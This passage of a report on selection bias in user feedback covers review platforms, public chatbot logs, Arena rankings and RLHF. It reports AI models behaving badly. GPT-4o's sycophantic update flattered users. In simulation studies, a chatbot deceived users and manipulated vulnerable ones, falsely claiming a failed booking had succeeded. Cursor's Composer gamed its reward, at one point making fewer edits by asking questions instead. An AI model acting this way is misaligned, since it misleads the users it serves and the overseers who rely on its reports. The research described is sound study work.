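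Everyone in the first set answered, so their ratings show what the volunteers' ratings would be without selection. When nobody received an incentive, the required ratings averaged 4.02 stars. Two thirds of those who could choose whether to rate did so, and their average was 0.57 stars lower. Volunteers on Mechanical Turk therefore made employers look worse than they were, while voluntary reviews on Glassdoor were slightly more positive than those written for access. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that some employers encourage their staff to post good reviews on Glassdoor.

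The researchers also tested small payments and appeals to help other workers:

| Incentive | Share who chose to give a rating | Volunteers' average compared with required ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 0.57 stars lower |
| Extra 5 cents | No clear increase | 0.29 stars lower |
| Extra 15 cents | 83.9% | 0.30 stars lower |
| General appeal to help others | 81.5% | 0.05 stars higher |

Marinescu and colleagues conclude that incentives can reduce selection bias, since none of the last three gaps was statistically significant. But each of the experiment's 12 groups had only about 50 people. With the 15-cent payment, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 stars lower to 0.1 higher, and that range includes the gap found without any incentive. The 5-cent payment also seems to have halved the gap without attracting noticeably more people. Marinescu and colleagues think it may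 have changed who answered, but chance could explain the result just as well.

The 15 cents had almost no effect on the ratings given by people who had to answer. This differs from the result of the eBay experiment, perhaps because the employers being rated on Mechanical Turk didn't pay the 15 cents themselves.

The appeal to help others apparently changed what people said. Among those who had to answer, it lowered ratings by about a third of a star, perhaps because they didn't want to lead others into a bad job. Among those who could choose whether to answer, it seems to have attracted more people who liked their employers. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the average among volunteers was close to the average among those required to answer. Both estimates are statistically weak, but they illustrate how an average can be accurate only because two errors offset each other. If an AI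 company changed the wording of its request, it could unknowingly upset such a balance.

### Paying for detail instead of praise

The Chinese shopping site Taobao tried to keep payment for feedback from affecting how favorable it was. From March 2012, sellers could promise a small rebate, in cash or as a store coupon, to buyers who left useful feedback. Taobao's software judged usefulness by a comment's length and content, including whether it mentioned the product's main features. Complaints qualified as easily as praise, and sellers couldn't choose which buyers received the rebate.

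*Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2016) examined nearly 7 million purchases from 12,857 sellers over six months. About 61% of the sellers offered a rebate at least once. The average cash rebate was 1.41 yuan, or about 20 US cents.

Li and colleagues compared feedback on the same product from the same seller in months with and without a rebate. Buyers wrote longer comments when there was a rebate, but the share of positive ratings fell very slightly.

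This result is encouraging for a company that wants to pay for honest ratings, but Taobao's system makes it hard to interpret. When a buyer left no feedback, Taobao entered a positive rating automatically. If the totals include those ratings, each rating a buyer did leave replaced an automatic positive one, which could hide a small increase in praise among buyers who left feedback. Sellers also had buyers' phone numbers, and some called repeatedly to ask them to change a bad rating.

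Selection did appear among the sellers, as those with a higher share of positive ratings were more likely to offer rebates. Li and colleagues argue that only a seller who expects good reviews wants to pay for honest ones. Shoppers seem to have understood this, since sales were nearly 30% higher when a product carried a rebate. Ratings without comments also increased, although they couldn't earn the buyer a rebate. The increase in sales is 36% in the journal version of *Buying reputation as a signal of quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2020).

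Someone who read only the comments on products with rebates would therefore get a fair account of those products but too favourable a view of Taobao as a whole. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it let the firms that build on its models decide whether to reward their users for feedback. Firms with good products would have more reason to offer rewards, so the provider would hear less from users of bad products.

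In 2016 Amazon banned reviews written in exchange for free or discounted products, except through Vine, a programme in which Amazon selects the reviewers. Sellers could no longer pick reviewers who were likely to be generous, but the reviewers Amazon chose still weren't a random sample of customers.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Reward | Share who accepted | Direction of selection | Behaviour change | Outcome |
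|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored car insurance | 4.6% off at first, then a price based on the score | About 10% to 20% finished | Safer drivers joined | About 30% fewer claims during full monitoring | Estimated 24% rise in the insurer's profit |
| Glassdoor's access rule | More reviews and salary reports | Unknown | Fewer extreme opinions; studies disagree on the average | Unknown | Some industry rankings changed |
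| Mechanical Turk experiment | 15 cents on top of 20 | 84%, compared with 67% without an incentive | Unpaid volunteers were more critical | Payment had no clear effect on required ratings | Smaller gap, but too few people to be sure |
| Taobao rebates | About 20 US cents, or a coupon | 61% of sellers offered one; share of buyers unknown | Better sellers took part | Longer comments, no increase in praise | Sales 29% to 36% higher |
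| AT&T GigaPower | $29 off a monthly bill of $99 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | AT&T ended it in 2016 |

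## Who contributes when an AI service is free in return for data

Evidence about drivers and shoppers can show how people respond to an offer, but not who shares their chatbot conversations. Researchers and companies have collected such conversations by running AI services that were free to anyone who shared their data. The logs don't include people who declined the offer, so researchers can compare contributors only with users of another service, and often they have had no comparison group.

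### Free ChatGPT for people who agreed to publication

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online in April 2023, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors had to agree twice to let the researchers collect and publish their conversations, but they didn't need an account. By May 2024, the researchers had about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

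Zhao and colleagues hosted the chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models and demonstrations, so they think most users had some connection to the IT industry. People also posted the link on several Reddit forums, whose members may be overrepresented. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9% were requests for help with writing and only 6.7% were about coding, although the researchers had expected that these users might ask a lot of coding questions.

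The users' locations suggest that some also came because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT where they lived. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, and 30% came from Russia, China and Hong Kong, where ChatGPT wasn't offered. Only 53% of the messages were in English. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people wrote with these chatbots, lists three groups who might have preferred them to a regular ChatGPT account: people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted explicit or prohibited content. A discount on a paid API would appeal to few people in the first two groups.

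Two automated tools checked the messages for toxic content, including sexual, hateful and violent material. At least one tool flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.73%, so the measured rate depends heavily on the tool used. Zhao and colleagues checked some of the messages that only one tool had flagged and judged most of them toxic. They acknowledge that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of the personal details people reveal to chatbots, similarly warns that the design may have encouraged sensitive or disallowed requests.

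OpenAI's moderation tool classified 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual. These logs therefore contain a lot of erotic fiction, but the high toxicity rate doesn't mean they contain many requests for help with poisons or weapons.

### Heavy users and missing conversations

The closest thing to a comparison group for WildChat is a set of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot that people could use without agreeing to publish anything. *AI Fiction in the Wild* cites research that found heavy users were more dominant in WildChat than in a random sample of Copilot logs. However, this difference may be due to how people use the two products, since a person might use Copilot for a quick search and a free GPT-4 chatbot to write a novel.

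Some of the heavy users may have been computer programs, since a free service with no accounts can't easily stop someone from connecting a script to it. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) runs the same analyses on Copilot logs and on a later version of WildChat that extends to July 2025. It excludes 3,099 IP addresses from the WildChat data. These were fewer than 1 in 500 of the addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. The paper also reports huge spikes in daily traffic late in the period and activity that didn't look like conversation.

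The researchers who publish the logs also choose which conversations readers see. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public release of the later version contains only conversations that weren't flagged as toxic. Someone who downloaded it to measure misuse would find very little, even though the chatbots had attracted an unusual amount. The release also leaves out any harmless conversations that the tools flagged by mistake.

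### A website for trying out new models

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a million conversations from a different kind of free service. Between April and August 2023, the researchers' website let anyone chat with 25 AI models without registering. Users accepted terms that allowed the researchers to publish their conversations. To keep people interested, the researchers regularly published rankings of the models.

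Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models, and that everyday users might behave differently. Most questions in the English conversations were about coding and software. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, shows a group of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while WildChat has more creative writing and a group of requests for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney. The two chatbot services attracted noticeably different requests, even though both were free, required no registration and were open at the same time.

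A topic can appear often in the data even if few people are interested in it. Zheng and colleagues found groups of nearly identical prompts that a script may have submitted in bulk, and they warn that their topic figures might not reflect what people really ask about.

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message in 5% of the conversations, but the rate varied widely between models on the same website. Users sent flagged messages in 3.2% of their conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, and in 22.8% of those with Vicuna-33B, a larger version. When users sent flagged messages, Vicuna-33B produced flagged content in 95% of the conversations, so people who wanted explicit material may have learned which model would supply it. Repeated prompts could also account for some of the difference. Refusals don't always keep such users away. GPT-4 produced flagged content in only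 30% of the conversations where users sent flagged messages, but it still received such messages in 5% of all its conversations.

People also behave differently when they are testing a chatbot than when they need its help. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users tend to send adversarial and explicit prompts early on. Users who start with an outrageous request to test the chatbot poorly represent customers who make one after weeks of ordinary work.

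### From public logs to safety tools

Zheng and colleagues soon used the conversations they had collected for safety research, training a moderation model to classify harmful messages. They took the 1,000 most clearly flagged messages in each of five categories, such as hate and self-harm, and added 1,000 ordinary messages. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each label, and they trained a small version of Vicuna to produce both.

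On a test of 110 hand-labelled messages, the trained model scored 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.35 for Vicuna before training and 0.71 for GPT-4. OpenAI's newer moderation tool scored 0.36, but the test was bound to be hard for it, since the messages were chosen mainly because an earlier version of the tool had missed them.

An excess of bad behaviour in the data is useful for training a classifier, but some kinds were much rarer than others. Of the million conversations, 33,968 had flagged sexual content and only 863 had flagged content about self-harm, so the 1,000 self-harm messages must have come from fewer than 1,000 conversations. If most of those were people testing a chatbot's limits, the moderation model learned little about how someone in real distress writes.

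Zheng and colleagues also selected 50 conversations in which users tried to get round a model's safeguards, and used them to compare models. Llama 2 gave harmful answers in 16% of these tests, and Alpaca, an open model without safety training, did so in 74%. These percentages are useful for comparing the two models, but they don't estimate how often either would cause harm in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the conversations for their difficulty.

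*WildFeedback* (2024) searches WildChat's logs for signs that users were satisfied or dissatisfied with an answer, and uses them to train models. In a check against human judgement, its automated method found only 48% of the messages in which users were dissatisfied, compared with 74% of those in which they were satisfied, so a complaint may not reach the model even when an unhappy user contributes the conversation.

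### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

Meta tried an even more direct exchange in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a free chatbot for adults in the United States. Users agreed that Meta could release selected conversations for research, but they could untick a box to exclude any conversation from the data. They could also give each message a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs down, the site asked whether the message was off topic, incorrect, rude or spam, and the chatbot apologised and sometimes asked what it should have done.

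Shuster and colleagues argued that a public service would attract people with interests of their own, whereas paid workers mostly follow a researcher's instructions. But they also expected that some visitors wouldn't bother to give useful feedback and others would try to sabotage it. They called the cooperative contributors helpers and the rest trolls.

To find the trolls, the researchers first trained a model on part of the feedback and used it to predict the rest. If a user had labelled a message "safe" and the model predicted "unsafe", the label was suspicious. This approach judges each label separately, so it can't distinguish a troll from a helper who clicked the wrong button. The researchers therefore also counted each user's suspicious labels, assuming that someone who lies once will probably lie again.

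They tested these methods on a dataset in which they knew who the trolls were:

| How the model learned | Errors when half the contributors were trolls | Errors when all were helpers |
|---|---|---|
| From all the feedback | 31% | 4% |
| After removing suspicious labels | 19% | 5% |
| After removing suspicious labels and users | 12% | 5% |
| After removing every troll, using the known answers | 8% | 4% |

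Trolls did damage even when they mislabelled only unsafe messages, marking them as safe. A companion paper, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), reports an error rate of 21% in this case.

Filtering by user may remove people who are right, because the method treats those who often disagree with the majority as unreliable. This test couldn't reveal that problem. If most contributors label any mention of a lethal dose as unsafe, a pharmacist who labels such questions as safe looks like a troll. Removing the pharmacist's labels would make the remaining data more consistent but less accurate. The method also can't correct for the absence of people who never contributed.

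Meta then trained a new version of the chatbot on the volunteers' conversations and feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that people preferred the new version to the original and that it gave safer answers in difficult situations. Volunteers' data can evidently improve a model even when some of the volunteers are trying to ruin it.

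### How votes on Arena become a ranking

The voting site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, grew out of the website that produced LMSYS-Chat-1M. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The visitor gets free access to models that may cost money elsewhere. The companies behind the models get prompts and votes, along with a public ranking that can attract customers and investors.

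Arena can't rank models by how often they win, because one model may have faced weaker opponents than another. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B is:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Here a and b are the two strengths, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the votes. If A has a strength of 6 and B a strength of 2, A should win 75% of their contests. If a third model, C, has a strength of 1, B should beat it 67% of the time and A should beat it 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

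The formula treats all voters as if they had the same taste. Suppose 70% of software developers prefer model A to model B, but only 30% of other people do. A wins 62% of the contests if developers cast 80% of the votes, but only 38% if they cast 20%. The ranking can therefore reverse without any change to either model.

### Who votes, and what they ask

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena using records of about 2 million contests. It describes the site's users as skewed towards developers and fond of puzzles and maths problems. One set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded anyone who wanted to compare two models on a long contract.

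Arena's voters have changed over time. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian prompts rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese prompts peaked at 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a separate ranking for Chinese, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. The new ranking may therefore have changed who contributed, much as a larger discount can.

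These shifts make old and new models harder to compare. Arena stops showing many older models to voters, but their past results stay in the calculation. A model that Arena retired in 2023 earned its score mostly from English prompts, while its successors also had to answer in Russian. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

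Voters also repeat prompts. About 20% of the nearly 200,000 prompts that Arena sent to the AI company Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates. A company that receives many of one month's prompts can therefore partly predict the next month's.

Companies receive unequal shares of Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 models that anyone can download got 29.7% between them. Arena showed some companies' models to voters far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%.

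### Choosing which results to publish

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes the highest score introduces a kind of selection that doesn't depend on who chooses to vote. Every score is partly luck, because it depends on which prompts and voters a model happens to get, so the highest score will tend to be a lucky one. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other companies' models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

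The gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error, about 20 points for each, so it doesn't show that the ranking was malfunctioning. A company could gain that much from luck alone with only two attempts, and the expected gain would be larger with 27.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they say their experience of entering models in Arena prompted the study. Arena's organisers publicly disputed the paper. They had published a policy in December 2024 promising to show models to voters at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues say they still saw large differences afterwards.

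### Asking a balanced panel instead

Researchers can test how much a ranking depends on its volunteers by recruiting the voters instead. For the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to talk to two unnamed models at once and compare them. They recruited similar numbers from each of 22 groups, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data. Each participant chose the topic and had to send at least three messages before voting.

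Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 28 models overall. Below it, the order depended on who was voting, and on their age most of all. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from Mistral AI, shows how much this can matter:

| Magistral Medium's rank among 28 models | Aged 18 to 34 | Aged 55 and over |
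|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 5th |
| Britain | 2nd | 10th |

Magistral Medium would have ranked first on a website whose voters were all Americans under 35, but tenth on one whose voters were all Britons over 55. Arena's voters are less uniform than either group, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds substantial differences between groups in Arena's data over which of two models is better.

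The balanced panel didn't help much in comparing the models' safety. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with only 10% for the overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, but the researchers think that ordinary conversations rarely tested safety. Recruiting a representative panel therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask a question that elicits a harmful answer. Users of Arena and LMSYS-Chat-1M are unrepresentative, but they often test the models' limits.

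HUMAINE's participants were also volunteers in one sense, since they had all signed up to take paid surveys on Prolific. The census weights corrected for age, ethnicity and politics, but not for education or willingness to take paid surveys. Petrova and colleagues all work at Prolific, which sells access to survey participants and so benefits if companies distrust rankings based on volunteers.

### Who clicks the thumbs in ChatGPT

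Users of ChatGPT rate its answers without reward. Of the 526 respondents to Cooper and Zafiroglu's May 2023 survey, 76% had given a thumbs up or thumbs down, 63% had judged a second answer against the first after asking ChatGPT to try again, and 29% had written a comment.

The share of all ChatGPT users who rate its answers could be far lower than 76%, because the researchers sought out people who had given feedback. They advertised on forums for AI enthusiasts and used screening questions on Prolific about chatbot use and feedback. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men and 21% had worked in AI or data science. At the time, only about one in seven American adults had ever used ChatGPT.

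The survey is more informative about differences among people who give feedback. Of the 400 respondents who gave details of their thumbs ratings, 53% said they rated answers at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. If that is typical, a small group of people who rate habitually supplies most of the ratings. People who had used other AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, the form of feedback that can explain what went wrong.

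Users who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, report a bug or describe how the model performed on their own tasks. Expressing a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives. OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT, but these users seem to have seen feedback as a way to improve the product. A provider that counted complaints about harm in such comments would probably underestimate how common harm is.

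### What ordinary accounts contain

Researchers outside AI companies can avoid some of these problems by asking users to share their records. European privacy law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited ChatGPT users on Prolific who requested their conversation histories from OpenAI and donated them.

The donated histories had more messages per conversation and covered longer periods of use than those in WildChat, even those of WildChat's heaviest users. The donors most often described using ChatGPT for learning and education. About 30% paid for a subscription. They had written most of their messages before they knew of the study, so they had little chance to change their behavior for the researchers.

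The donors were an unusual group too. They needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify, which alone would make their use look more sustained than that of WildChat users. They also had to be willing to share all their conversations, and someone who had asked ChatGPT about an affair or an addiction had good reason to decline.

Still, donated histories can include conversations from people who have told OpenAI not to train on their data. The company's own research may leave these people out. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded users who had switched training off and organizations with business contracts. Any AI company that studies only the conversations it is allowed to train on will miss the same groups.

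### Which way the bias runs

Zhao and colleagues ran the same moderation tool over several public collections, which makes it possible to compare what people contribute under different arrangements:

| Collection | How a conversation got into it | User messages flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users agreed to publication before they could start a free chat | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users tried out models on a free public website | 3.08% |
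| Open Assistant | Members of the public wrote prompts for an open dataset | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users picked out conversations they wanted to share | 0.16% |

The tool flagged messages in WildChat about 38 times as often as in ShareGPT, although the users of both were talking to OpenAI's models. ShareGPT's users decided what to share after they had seen the whole conversation, and most would presumably have kept an embarrassing one to themselves. WildChat's users had to agree to share before they typed anything, but they were anonymous, so an embarrassing message carried less risk. The two groups also consisted of different people who spoke different languages, so the way the data was collected may not explain the whole difference. The LMSYS figure comes from a sample of only 1,000 conversations.

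A firm that shares its API data for a discount is more like a ShareGPT user than a user of a free, anonymous chatbot. The provider knows who the firm is, and the firm can check what a project contains before deciding whether to share it. The firm also gains nothing by sharing the conversations most likely to cause trouble. The shared data therefore probably contains too little sensitive material, whereas a free, anonymous chatbot probably collects too much adversarial material. This is an inference from how the services work, since nobody appears to have measured the toxicity of traffic shared for a discount.

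Ordinary people may often discuss sensitive subjects with AI. HUMAINE's participants could choose any topic, and the most common was health, at 12.9% of conversations. OpenAI tells customers who share API traffic to leave out sensitive material, so many such conversations should be missing from the data it receives.

Adding data from a free public chatbot would mostly bring in sexual content and attempts to test the model's limits, and the patients asking about their medicines would still be missing. The combined failure rate would also depend on how much data came from each source. If 6% of the free chatbot's conversations and 1% of the discounted customers' conversations went wrong, an equal mixture would give a rate of 3.5%. Doubling the free chatbot's traffic would raise it to 4.3%, even though the model hadn't become any worse.

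## What self-selected feedback does to training and safety measurement

An unrepresentative sample can make a provider's model worse as well as its estimate of the failure rate wrong. When a company trains on feedback, contributors' preferences shape the answers everyone gets, including customers who refused to share.

### From a biased sample to a biased model

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about a medicine briefly, by giving the usual dose, or carefully, by first asking what else the person takes. Half its users are hobbyists, who prefer the brief answer 80% of the time. The other half are patients, who prefer it 10% of the time. If everyone voted, the brief answer would narrowly lose, with 45% of the votes.

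But only contributors vote, and 90% of them are hobbyists. The brief answer therefore wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73% of the votes.

Reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also behind Arena's rankings, to predict how often people will prefer one answer to another from the gap between their scores. To match a 73% vote, the brief answer has to score ln(0.73 / 0.27) = 0.995 points more than the careful one. If everyone had voted, it would have scored 0.201 points less than the careful one.

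Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. Most methods also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and the strength of that penalty is called β. If the model can give only these two answers, the best result it can reach is:

new odds of a brief answer = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

If the model originally gave each answer half the time and β is 0.25, the new odds are about 53 to 1 in favor of the brief answer. The model now gives that answer 98% of the time, although more than a quarter of the votes were for the other one.

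| Chance of getting the preferred answer | Before training | After training on contributors' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 50% | 79% |
| Patients | 50% | 11% |
| All users | 50% | 45% |
| Contributors | 50% | 72% |

A provider that tested the trained model with contributors would see a large improvement, even though the average user would have been better off if the provider hadn't trained the model.

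Training on votes from a representative sample wouldn't please everyone either. The chatbot would give the careful answer 69% of the time, which would suit 65% of patients but only 39% of hobbyists. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes this objection to averaging in general: if 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, training on the average produces direct answers.

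*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model must misrepresent a group with distinctive preferences by at least an amount proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the feedback. Cutting that share from half to a tenth raises the minimum by 80%, while cutting it again to a hundredth adds only another 10%. The proof assumes unlimited feedback, so collecting more votes in the same proportions wouldn't lower the minimum.

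They also derive a lower bound on how badly the trained model serves the group. With everything else fixed, this bound is proportional to 1/β², so halving the penalty β quadruples it. In a test with film reviews, most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored the minority's preference for short ones.

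### When the missing people ask different questions

A reward model scores an answer together with the prompt, so hobbyists' votes can outweigh patients' votes only on questions that both groups ask. If only patients ask about medicines, the problem is a shortage of examples. With 100 votes from patients, a provider's estimate of how often they prefer the brief answer would typically be off by about 3 percentage points. With 10 votes, it would typically be off by more than 9. With no votes from patients, the reward model would have to extrapolate from conversations about films.

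Reward model scores don't necessarily reveal the problem. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that reward models put similarly large gaps between the scores of answers whether raters agreed or were divided about them, even when the training data included every rater's vote.

Some researchers train a separate reward model for each group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) did this in a small controlled experiment, described in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. Using separate models raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

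Chakraborty and colleagues' method also learns separate reward models, then trains the assistant to serve whichever group is worst off. But *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) shows that this method performs poorly when that group is a minority. The paper's alternative learns traits that the groups share, so the majority's votes help fit the minority's reward model. A company could use any of these methods for patients who contribute a little data, but none can recover the preferences of patients who contribute nothing and differ from everyone else.

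### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

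OpenAI blames the ratings only partly. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had looked good separately but may have combined badly. Together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

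The same weakness affected the checks before release. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so a taste for flattery could have distorted both the training and the test. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, though none of its release checks specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

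The episode is good evidence that ratings can reward behaviour a company doesn't want. It isn't evidence about discounts, since OpenAI's account mentions no payment for ratings. It also doesn't show that selection was to blame, because OpenAI published no comparison between people who rated answers and people who didn't. If everyone enjoys flattery in the moment, a random sample of users would have rewarded it too.

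Among its remedies, OpenAI proposed an opt-in test phase for users who want to give it direct feedback. Those testers would also be self-selected.

### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more carefully measured experiment that Meta ran on its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can add a heart to an answer by pressing and holding it. They do this for about 1 message in 1,000, mostly in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which they bond with the chatbot, and often as they say goodbye.

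The researchers collected a million examples, including 100,000 with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. They labelled the other 900,000 as negative, whether the user had disliked the answer or just never used hearts.

Meta then trained three versions of its Llama 3 model. All three used reward models for helpfulness and safety, which Meta had built from paid raters' judgements, but they gave different weights to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

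| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The strongest version got hearts on 28 more messages in every 100,000, but it was also more cheerful and less helpful for everyone, according to Meta's paid raters. It sometimes ended conversations unprompted, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart.

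Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users had already been giving the most. Training therefore favoured the conversations that supplied its feedback. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people rarely add a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering out such examples helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the safety reward model to compensate.

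Across ten other versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts. This is strong evidence that the model predicts hearts, but it doesn't show what the majority who gave no feedback thought. Retention is a better check because Meta can observe it for everyone. New users who gave hearts to more of the answers they received on their first day were more likely to be active a week later, though this may be because enthusiastic people do both.

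Users mostly give a heart when they are delighted. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that when people leave feedback of any kind, it is more often because something broke, so a provider that trained on complaints could end up with a different bias.

### A small group with a large effect

A minority of users can also strongly influence a model if the model can recognise them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement, and the background descriptions of these users contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

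After training, the chatbot encouraged the vulnerable 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The change would barely have shown in an average over all users, and the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. A provider that checked only shared API traffic might also miss the problem, since firms are likely to withhold therapy conversations.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and gave worse ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. Training therefore taught the chatbot to claim it had made the booking. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. Ratings can miss this sort of problem even if every user rates every answer, because people don't complain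 about errors they haven't noticed.

Other AI models played the users, and the researchers acknowledge that this feedback isn't always realistic. They argue that the danger remains as long as a few real people would rate answers similarly.

### Models that train on their users every day

Cursor, an AI code editor, trains its Composer model continually on what programmers do with it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which the data-science site Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. This cycle can produce a new version every five hours.

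In a comparison between versions, the new Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the programmer's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and colleagues don't specify whose sessions they trained on, but the sessions probably came from users with Privacy Mode off. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on a customer's code and prompts only when that setting is off. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*.

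If those terms applied to Composer's training, the model learned mostly from people who work alone. A programmer at a bank may have different habits, such as following strict rules for changing old code, and Composer would get no reward for learning them.

Cursor also created a selection problem by accident. Composer reads files and runs programs by writing commands known as tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid one. An invalid call on a difficult task therefore removed a likely failure from the data, and training made such calls more common. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. At another point, Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell steeply before Cursor changed the reward.

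Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each trick the model learns works like a bug report. This is a fair point about users whose sessions Cursor can study, but programmers in Privacy Mode can be just as annoyed, and their reactions don't reach the training data.

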